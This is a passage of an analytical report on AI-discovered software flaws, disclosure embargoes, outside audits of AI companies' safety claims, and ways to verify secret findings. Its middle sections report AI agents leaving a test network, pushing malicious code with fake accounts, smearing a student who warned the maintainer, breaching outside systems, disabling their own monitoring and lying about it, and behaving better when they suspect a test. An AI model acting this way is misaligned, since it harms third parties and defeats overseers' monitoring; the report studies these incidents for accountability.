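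Bachmeyer concludes that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a publicly available model as already public. Honest people who find the same flaw will report it but criminals won't, so maintainers can't know who else has it. Secrecy also slows the repair, because fewer people can write and test it, and that delay is wasted if secrecy gives no protection. Linus Torvalds made a similar argument about the Linux kernel in May, and Coopersmith told the list that the maintainers of three widely used internet name servers seemed to agree.

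Filippo Valsorda, who formerly led security for Google's programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers used to owe finders a quick response in return for their rare insight and confidentiality. Now, he argues, maintainers and attackers can both ask a model to find vulnerabilities, and the time to decide which findings are real is scarce.

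The argument is weaker when access to the best models is restricted. Valsorda concedes in a footnote that not everyone can run them, and expects freely downloadable models to catch up in one to three months. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months. A flaw that only a restricted model can find could stay secret longer than most repairs take.

ROI AI, a company that promotes AI analysis of security reports, made most of the case for secrecy on the mailing list. It argued that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, while publication puts them under pressure and helps attackers. It also doubted that duplicates were common, because nobody had called any of its dozen or so reports to one project a duplicate. Bachmeyer pointed out that this is poor evidence, since many maintainers no longer answer such reports. But Lang gave no rate of duplicates either. To settle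 the question, projects would have to publish how many embargoed flaws a second finder reports before the fix is released.

The PHP case supports both sides. Three organisations reported the same root cause within 13 days, which is what we would expect if Bachmeyer is right, though they were not entirely independent, since Calif worked in OpenAI's programme and used its GPT-5.6 Sol model. But the first known attack attempts came 67 days after the first report. If PHP had published everything on 11 August, attackers would have had the details throughout the repair, and two years of failed attempts to fix the flaw suggest that outside help would not have made the repair quick. An imperfect embargo was clearly better than none for a critical flaw that was hard to repair.

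A partial leak does more damage than it used to. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer who knew only roughly what an unpublished flaw was about and used AI agents to find it before the patch came out. Willison commented that open-source projects need new processes. Secrecy still has some value, because the developer needed the rumour to know where to look. Replications of Mythos's findings likewise succeeded much more often when the testers pointed a model to the right function.

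Embargoes can also give defenders time to prepare for the hours after a release. In July 2026 Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a flaw in WordPress, the website software, that let attackers run code without logging in. The search took about ten hours and $25 of computing. Exploits were public within hours of the patch, and attacks began in less than two days. An administrator who installs updates once a week would have been too late, so the protections that hosting companies set up in advance matter more as the time between patch and attack shrinks.

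### Limits that maintainers set

curl has changed its rules twice under the pressure of reports. It accepted none at all in July 2026, to give its maintainers a rest. Valsorda at first thought that this went too far, because ignoring a security report felt wrong, and a few days later had no argument left against it. The pause could delay the repair of a serious flaw by up to a month, which is a real cost, but exhausted maintainers also make mistakes and may quit.

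On 26 October curl began to handle flaws of low and medium severity in public, while keeping serious ones private. This fits the evidence better than a single rule for all flaws. A low-severity flaw is of little use to attackers, and public reports let finders see what others have already sent. Anthropic's November batch was an early test. Curl dealt with two thirds of it in 13 days, though most of those findings were ordinary bugs and needed no advisory. At some point somebody will probably underrate a serious flaw and publish it, because severity ratings differ so much between organisations.

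Other maintainers have objected to deadlines. FFmpeg, video software used by many of the world's largest technology companies, depends largely on volunteers. In 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for a video format from 1990s LucasArts games. The volunteers fixed it, but late that year they complained publicly that Google was using expensive AI to find obscure flaws and leaving unpaid people to repair them within 90 days. They wanted Google to send patches or money with its reports.

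Google argued that users deserve to know about a flaw even if nobody has repaired it, and that some maintainers would never act without a deadline. Both points are reasonable, and even a flaw in an obscure decoder can matter if an attacker can get FFmpeg to open a file in that format. But a deadline works by threatening embarrassment or lost sales, and volunteers have no sales to lose. The deadline can also make them work on the reported flaw before a more dangerous one. In July 2025 Google also began announcing which product was affected within a week of each report, without technical details. The developer's experience with a rumour in 2026 suggests that even this could do harm, although knowing that a flaw is somewhere in a program as large as FFmpeg makes it only slightly easier to find.

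Anthropic's OSS Scanner, OpenAI's Patch the Planet and the MDASH pilot now all send proposed fixes, which was the volunteers' main demand. A maintainer still has to check that each fix is correct, as curl found with one of Anthropic's.

### How many of the flaws do attackers use?

VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3%. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, notes that this is about the rate for all vulnerabilities. Attackers had used one of the 126 published entries that VulnCheck traced to Glasswing, in line with the one or two expected at a rate of 1.3%.

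Joos also writes that attackers now exploit half of all flaws within 80 days of publication, down from 120 the year before. This must mean half of the flaws that attackers exploit at all, because nearly 99% of flaws have no confirmed exploitation. Attackers used about 23% of the exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, when ordinary users had no chance to install a fix.

The 1.3% will rise as the flaws get older. If VulnCheck counted up to the end of June, any flaw published after 11 April had been public for fewer than 80 days. The count also ended before the WordPress and PHP flaws, which attackers exploited almost immediately. It includes only attacks that somebody noticed and confirmed.

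A low exploitation rate doesn't show that the findings are worthless. Attackers may have ignored a flaw because it was trivial, or because users had installed the fix before an exploit was ready, and in the second case the finding was useful. Attackers also exploit AI-found vulnerabilities about as often as others, so dismissing them for a low rate would mean dismissing most human findings too.

But the rate is a reason not to treat the number of findings as a measure of attacks prevented. If 1.3% is typical, a company that reports 1,000 published vulnerabilities has found about 13 that attackers would use. Nobody knows in advance which 13, so maintainers can't skip the rest, but they can start with flaws attackers can reach over the internet without logging in, as in PHP and WordPress. To estimate how much harm the search prevented, researchers would also need to know how many of those flaws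 attackers would have found without the published report. Neither VulnCheck's count nor Anthropic's dashboard can show that.

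## What can auditors and government institutes confirm about safety claims?

Outside auditors can confirm what an AI model did in a particular test and judge whether a company's safety argument is sound. Confirming that a model won't cause serious harm is much harder. In October 2026 the non-profit METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low, but found Anthropic's argument for that conclusion inadequate. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic published separate accounts of a test in which a Claude model had attacked a stranger's software project. The accounts agreed on most of what happened but not on why newer models behave better.

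### Why safety is harder to check than a flaw

Auditors can confirm a flaw with a proof of concept, but they can't prove a model safe, however many tests it passes. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, a tester who runs 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers give the model a million such tasks, it would do something dangerous in about 1,000 of them.

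Testers also have to decide which danger to look for. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. That result had no bearing on whether a model would attack strangers during a hacking exercise. AISI discovered that behaviour by accident in July.

Much of the other evidence is inside the company. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Someone testing the public product would have found the filters working and had no reason to suspect the gap. The public knows about it because Anthropic disclosed it.

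### METR's review of the misalignment argument

That disclosure was in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which explains why the company thinks its models won't cause a catastrophe. One part covers misalignment, meaning a model pursues something its developers did not intend. Anthropic now rates this risk in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this conclusion on eight claims. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely. Anthropic is less sure of its safeguards, and considers it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent a catastrophe if a model did have severe hidden misalignment in all situations.

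Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic wrote that version, so it chose the evidence METR would see. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions.

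METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That makes the agreement fragile, because Anthropic will have to show again for each more capable model that the model can't do much damage.

It is also hard to establish the limits of a model's abilities. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic before saying so with confidence. METR was evaluating research ability rather than covert harm, but auditors testing for covert abilities would presumably face the same problem, and would also have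 to allow for a model that hides what it can do.

METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This objection is serious because a method that gives a reassuring result whether the risk is low or high provides little evidence that the risk is low.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report can't see the examples, so they can't judge whether METR assessed them fairly.

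### More access, more redactions

METR has assessed Anthropic's models and reports several times in 2026, on terms that differ a good deal.

| METR's assessment | What METR had | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | Access to the model, a little company information | None mentioned |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview, ten working days with the model | Could review and edit METR's draft |
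| Misalignment argument, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's research, November | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Redacted most of the key evidence |

The September agreement was unpaid, and METR (2026) approved the final text after Anthropic's edits. An unpaid auditor has less reason to please the company than the security firms Anthropic engaged for Glasswing. But METR still depends on companies for access and might not be invited back after a harsh review. It also has a reason to report problems, because it raises money from donors to study whether companies will lose control of their AI agents.

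METR had much better access in November than in October, but the public saw much less of what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers. That reason is plausible, but it would also be convenient if some of the evidence was embarrassing. METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, which an ordinary edited summary would not have shown them.

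Deeper access did not make METR more lenient or much harsher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from AI-driven research was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In all these reviews, METR was more willing to accept Anthropic's estimate of the risk than the reasons Anthropic gave for it.

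METR's *Frontier Risk Report* describes a pilot in February and March in which METR examined four participating companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An auditor that works at several companies can notice when one of them treats a safeguard as optional that is routine at the others.

### The July 2026 test

In July AISI ran an exercise, similar to its earlier tests of Mythos Preview, in which an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Some agents had gone beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations.

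According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs of the exercise and found 19 such actions across ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%). TechSpot counts seven models in the exercise, so the other six had one such run in 79 between them.

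In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The project did not accept the code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which cites Reuters, Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, recognised the code as malicious and warned the maintainer. The agent then used another false account to discredit Demir. AISI's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm, but the warning came from a volunteer who did not know that a government test was under way.

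#### Where the two accounts agree

AISI and Anthropic published their analyses on the same day, 23 October. They worked from the same transcripts, which a small number of researchers on each side could read without redactions. Each had something to protect, because AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had made the model. Still, AISI said its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

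Willison was surprised that AISI had given the agents unrestricted network access. Since the filters were off too, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. He is right that this was a bad way to run the test, and AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default. But the test conditions can't fully explain the attacks, because models behaved very differently under the same conditions.

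Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. If that had been an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

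After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked separately whether the attack would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

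An auditor therefore can't rely on interviewing a model about what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, because every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that let it continue. In one, the model took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Anthropic found a similar bias in a separate incident involving Mythos 5.

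#### Where they differ

Anthropic examined all nine runs in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds, while AISI focused on the worst one and then tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, for runs in which it did not, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
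|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly didn't attack because it expected to fail, so it might attack if success looked more likely. Opus 5.5 usually reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, which is more reassuring if that reasoning is honest.

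AISI says it can't confidently credit alignment for the improvement from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. A model that recognises such a test may behave well because of it.

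Suspicion can also raise the measured attack rate. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. If it believed this, it may have attacked more often than it would in ordinary use, so its 32% attack rate could be too high. AISI points out that the attacks still broke the rules the model had been given.

Neither side can settle this with the evidence it has published. AISI lacks information about how Anthropic trained the models, and both sides depend heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. AISI's scenarios also used an Anthropic model, Opus 5, to simulate the surroundings, including in the runs that tested Opus 5. A test that the newer models can't tell from ordinary work would be more convincing. AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic and is sharing the transcripts with METR for further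 review.

### What companies find when they search their own records

In the AISI case, someone outside the company that made the model discovered the incident. When companies search their own records, outsiders have to trust both the search and the decision to publish.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, in three incidents. A testing partner had told the models that they had no internet access, but had connected them by mistake. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts in which models had internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while collecting files for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

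The audit was therefore useful before METR had read anything. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This search is far more thorough, but it may miss incidents in which a model justifies its actions persuasively. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic has said that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the incidents for this reason. Another Claude model reviewing the transcripts could be persuaded in the same way.

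OpenAI admitted in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and had compromised accounts on four other services. METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed the case before a US Senate subcommittee in September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

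One of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. The Australian government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Even a minor breach leaves the victim with work to do, such as searching its logs for signs of what the agent read. The victim can't start this work until somebody tells it about the breach, and a three-month delay makes the work harder.

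No one can calculate a rate of misbehaviour from the 19 cases, because OpenAI has not said how many runs it searched or how serious a case must be before it publishes. Nor can anyone use the number to compare OpenAI with other companies, because a company that looks carefully and publishes everything will have a longer list than one that does neither. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents weakened the company's monitoring, and that one of the agents then falsely denied it. Incidents that the monitoring misses for such reasons won't appear on any list.

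### What a SOC 2 report covers

Companies that sell AI products often show customers a SOC 2 report as proof that they take security seriously. The report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, although people call it a certificate. The controls are routines such as removing an employee's access on the day they leave, or reviewing changes before they go live. Every SOC 2 report covers security. The company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the correct processing of data, and which of its systems the auditor will examine.

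A Type 1 SOC 2 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether a company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. These reports help a customer judge whether an AI company looks after its passwords. They don't show whether the company's agent will follow instructions hidden in an email, or whether its model would attack a stranger's project.

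The company being examined pays the auditor and often uses another firm's software to collect the evidence. In March 2026 an anonymous author who claimed to be a former customer accused one such firm, Delve, of fabricating evidence and of preparing auditors' conclusions for accounting firms to sign with little checking. Delve denied this, saying that it provides software and templates and that independent auditors write and issue the reports.

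If the accusation is true, the affected reports are worthless, however strict the standard is. Delve's answer doesn't settle the question, because an independent auditor can still sign a conclusion that someone else has written. An investigator could check by asking a sample of Delve's customers for evidence of the meetings and tests described in their reports.

### Levels of assurance and the law

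"Audited" can mean anything from reading a company's document to months of work inside its offices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. The levels range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of the most advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

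METR's October review probably wouldn't reach even the first level, since METR read the company's argument and examined no systems. The investigation of Anthropic's four incidents is closer to a real audit. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. This matters because an auditor who sees only the files about known incidents can't discover unknown ones. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it.

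Anthropic agreed to all this voluntarily, and current law would have required much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to state how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but a developer can comply by stating that it involved none. They must also report critical safety incidents to a state agency within 15 days, though this doesn't guarantee that a foreign victim will hear about them.

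The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and report serious incidents, but lets them do the evaluation themselves. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to use independent evaluators, unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, so a company under the Act can no longer be sure of choosing its own auditor.

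## How can a finding be checked while its details are secret?

Outsiders can check parts of a secret finding. A company can publish a fingerprint of its report now and the report later, prove that an attack works without revealing how it works, or let a named expert read everything. In December 2026 two AI companies announced weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but used none of these methods in public. The evidence so far is the companies' word, supported by government agencies that also keep the details secret.

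### The December 2026 statement

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The fault is in the underlying mathematics, so changing the code won't remove it, and users will have to move to other algorithms. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. They are withholding the names of the weak algorithms, the methods they used and the exact dates of discovery.

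The NSA, the US eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, announced the discoveries with two other agencies on 2 December. It saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists the discovery was new and valid, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

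If both companies had separately found the same weakness, that would be strong evidence that it's real, because two mistaken analyses rarely agree. But the companies haven't said that they found the same one. Without the dates of the discoveries, outsiders also can't tell whether one team had heard of the other's result.

The British confirmation adds some support because the NCSC has no AI model to sell, but it is unclear whether British mathematicians worked through the attack or relied on the NSA's assessment. The word "valid" also doesn't indicate how much weaker the algorithms are. The companies are moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, which is better evidence that they believe their own findings. A reader can be fairly confident that the discovery is real, but has little basis for judging how serious it is.

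NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed research results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. This does not appear to be another confirmation. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement seems to refer to different work, which Anthropic had published on 30 November. Outside cryptographers had already examined that work and found no threat to cryptography in use, which they could do within days because they had the papers.

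#### What outsiders have worked out

Filippo Valsorda, the former Go security lead, studied which algorithms the NSA singled out in its guidance and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many websites use to prove their identity, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes him alongside Matthew Prince, head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that elliptic curves and the older RSA method are both affected. According to Soghoian, Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one curve, P-256, was broken.

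These hints agree, but they may come from the same few people. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) is more cautious than its title and notes that no public paper explains what is wrong with the curve.

Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. The best attack previously known on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. If a new attack took 2^100 steps, it would be about 270 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken. But a computer that performed a billion billion steps per second would still need about 40,000 years to find one key.

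#### News since 5 December

Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and let the agency see significant findings first, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. They also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements. If they did, many academic cryptographers could no longer check such findings, because they have no clearance and some could not get one.

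### Publishing a fingerprint first

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one. For example, the common hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a hash that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work out the text from its hash, or to find two texts with the same hash.

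A researcher can use this to commit to a report without showing it:

1. In March she writes, "In version 2.1, a file name longer than 255 characters overwrites memory," and adds a long random number.
2. She publishes only the hash of this text.
3. She sends the report privately to the maintainer, who releases a fix in June.
4. She then publishes the full text, including the random number. Anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one from March.

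If the two hashes match, she has not changed the report since March. Without the random number, someone could guess the report's contents by hashing millions of likely sentences until one matched.

Anthropic publishes hashes of its Glasswing findings in a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each hash covers a long document that includes the faulty code's location, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a hash of the proof of concept, so the text would be very difficult to guess. Anthropic also fixes the order and spacing of the document, because a single extra space would change the hash.

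The document includes the severity ratings that Claude and the outside security firm gave at the time. If the firm later changes its rating, the public page shows both versions. Anthropic therefore can't quietly lower a rating after a maintainer disagrees with it, so the revealed entries are useful for testing whether Claude exaggerates severity.

A hash shows only that the text of a report existed by the time the hash became public. It doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, or that the finder didn't copy it from somebody else's report.

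The "Date committed" for each entry in Anthropic's ledger comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or published the hash. The discovery time inside the document also comes from Anthropic. The ledger apparently wasn't updated between 22 May and late August, so an outsider can't confirm a commitment date in June. Anyone who needs the true date, for example to settle who found a flaw first, has to look for the hash in an old copy of the page. Anthropic could solve this by having an independent timestamping service sign each version of the ledger.

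#### What happens to withdrawn entries

A claimant can also mislead readers by publishing many hashes and revealing only the successes. Someone could commit to ten contradictory predictions, reveal the one that came true and pass the hash check. Anthropic's rule against this is never to remove a hash from the ledger. Readers can therefore count the entries it has not revealed, though they can learn much less about those it withdraws.

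| When Anthropic withdraws a finding | What outsiders can still see |
|---|---|
| Before revealing it | The hash, the commitment date and the word "withdrawn" |
| After revealing it, with the report left online | The full report, which they can check against the hash |
| After revealing it, with the report taken down | The hash and identifiers, but not the text |

When Anthropic withdraws a finding, outsiders can't tell why, even though only false findings count against Claude's accuracy. Withdrawn and duplicate entries together make up about 28% of the ledger.

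Anthropic has a good reason to hide some of these texts, since a withdrawn report may describe a real flaw that nobody has fixed. But it could label every withdrawal with a reason, such as "false", "already known" or "edited", and link each edited entry to its replacement, while revealing almost nothing to an attacker.

### Proving that an attack works

Some attacks on cryptography are easy to check. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. According to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so the finder can share the code and others can confirm that it recovers keys and signs messages of their choice.

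For an attack this fast, the finder doesn't need to share the code. An outsider can create a new key pair, keep the secret key, and send the finder the public key and a message. If the finder returns a valid signature on that message, the attack almost certainly works, and the outsider has learned nothing about the method.

The AES attack is harder to check because it is a subtle speed-up rather than a full break. A computer can verify a formal proof of it, but human experts still have to check that the theorem describes the right thing. A challenge would also fail for a 2^100 attack on P-256, since nobody could finish the calculation. The finder could at best demonstrate the attack on a much smaller curve, and experts would then have to judge whether it works at full size.

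#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a secret exists without revealing it. *A quick look at zero-knowledge proofs* (Bernstein and Gregory, 2026) explains the standard example. A prover claims to have coloured the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points have the same colour. She wants to convince a checker without showing him the colouring.

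In each round she first swaps the colours at random, so all the red points might become blue and all the blue ones green. She locks each point's colour in a numbered box and hands over the boxes. The checker picks one connection, and she gives him the keys to the two boxes at its ends. If the colours differ, she passes the round and starts again with a new swap. Because of the swaps, the checker can't work out the whole colouring by combining what he sees in different rounds.

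If she is lying, at least one connection must have the same colour at both ends, so in a network with ten connections the checker has at least a 10% chance of catching her in each round. The method uses 100 rounds (the square of the number of connections), and her chance of passing them all is at most about 1 in 38,000. In software, commitments like the hashes above can replace the locked boxes.

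A computer can translate many other claims into a colouring problem, including "I know an input that makes this program overwrite its memory". In principle, a finder could prove this claim to the public while showing the input only to the maintainer. The translation is enormous for a large program because it has to represent every step the program takes.

Methods for checking a finding while its details are secret appear to be rarely used on real attacks. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* describes how Google kept the results of a major quantum computing breakthrough secret to prevent misuse. She writes that the secrecy backfired.

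A zero-knowledge proof can hide how an attack works, but the people checking it still have to know exactly what it proves. For the December findings, they would need to know the algorithm and how much faster the attack is, and the agencies don't want to reveal even the algorithm's name.

### Letting an expert read everything

| Method | What outsiders can confirm | What they still can't judge |
|---|---|---|
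| Hash | The text has not changed since the hash appeared | Whether the finding is real, new or serious |
| Challenge | The attack works on a key they chose | Attacks too slow to carry out |
| Zero-knowledge proof | One exactly worded claim is true | Whether the claim is new or important |
| Confidential review | A named expert considers the finding sound | How careful and independent the expert was |

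Only the expert can answer all the questions that matter to users, including how serious the finding is and whether it is new. The public has to trust the expert instead of a calculation, so it helps to know who the expert is. For the December findings, Whitehouse's confirmation comes closest to such an expert check, but he works for a government that shares secrets with the NSA.

Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He understands that people who know the details must currently keep them secret and risk losing access to further information if they speak. A better arrangement would let two or three reviewers say whether they had worked through the mathematics themselves and which of their conclusions depend on secret material. METR secured a similar right when Anthropic redacted evidence.

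### How much should stay secret?

The case for hiding the method is strong. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to decrypt them later, and no upgrade can protect messages they have copied. Replacing cryptography also takes far longer than a normal embargo. Britain's timetable gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an Axios report that some US intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work.

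But secrecy is less likely to last if two companies found the weaknesses separately. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". In their statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who believes that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Withholding the name of the algorithm is harder to justify than withholding the method. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even security experts struggled to judge the threat from the mixed messages, while Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity firms rose sharply. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and take important systems down. If they knew which algorithm was weak, they could replace it first. Valsorda thinks RSA and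 a larger curve might serve as a stopgap, but organisations can't rely on that without confirmation.

An official name would help attackers decide where to look. But they can read the same hints as everyone else, so withholding the name protects users less than it did before the hints appeared.

Unexplained secrets can also damage trust for decades. NSA engineers produced the starting numbers, or seeds, for NIST's elliptic curves in the late 1990s. Nobody later remembered exactly how, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. The question stayed open until October 2026, when Anthropic researchers showed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator. Robinson (2026) describes the case in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, written for the Internet Security Research Group, which received the $36,864 prize as a donation.

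Customers face a similar problem when a company withholds evidence about its product. flyingpenguin's *Seventy-Five Cents Gets You an Anthropic Mythos Killer* compares Mythos to a used car whose quality the buyer can't judge, because Anthropic published no working code for its most impressive attacks. That was a fair complaint about the April announcement, but the post goes too far in claiming that nobody can measure the model's quality. Customers with access can test it on their own software, and AISI has tested its attacks. The author also promotes his own free tool, which produced eight findings for about 75 cents. Two matched flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and he had not verified the other six.

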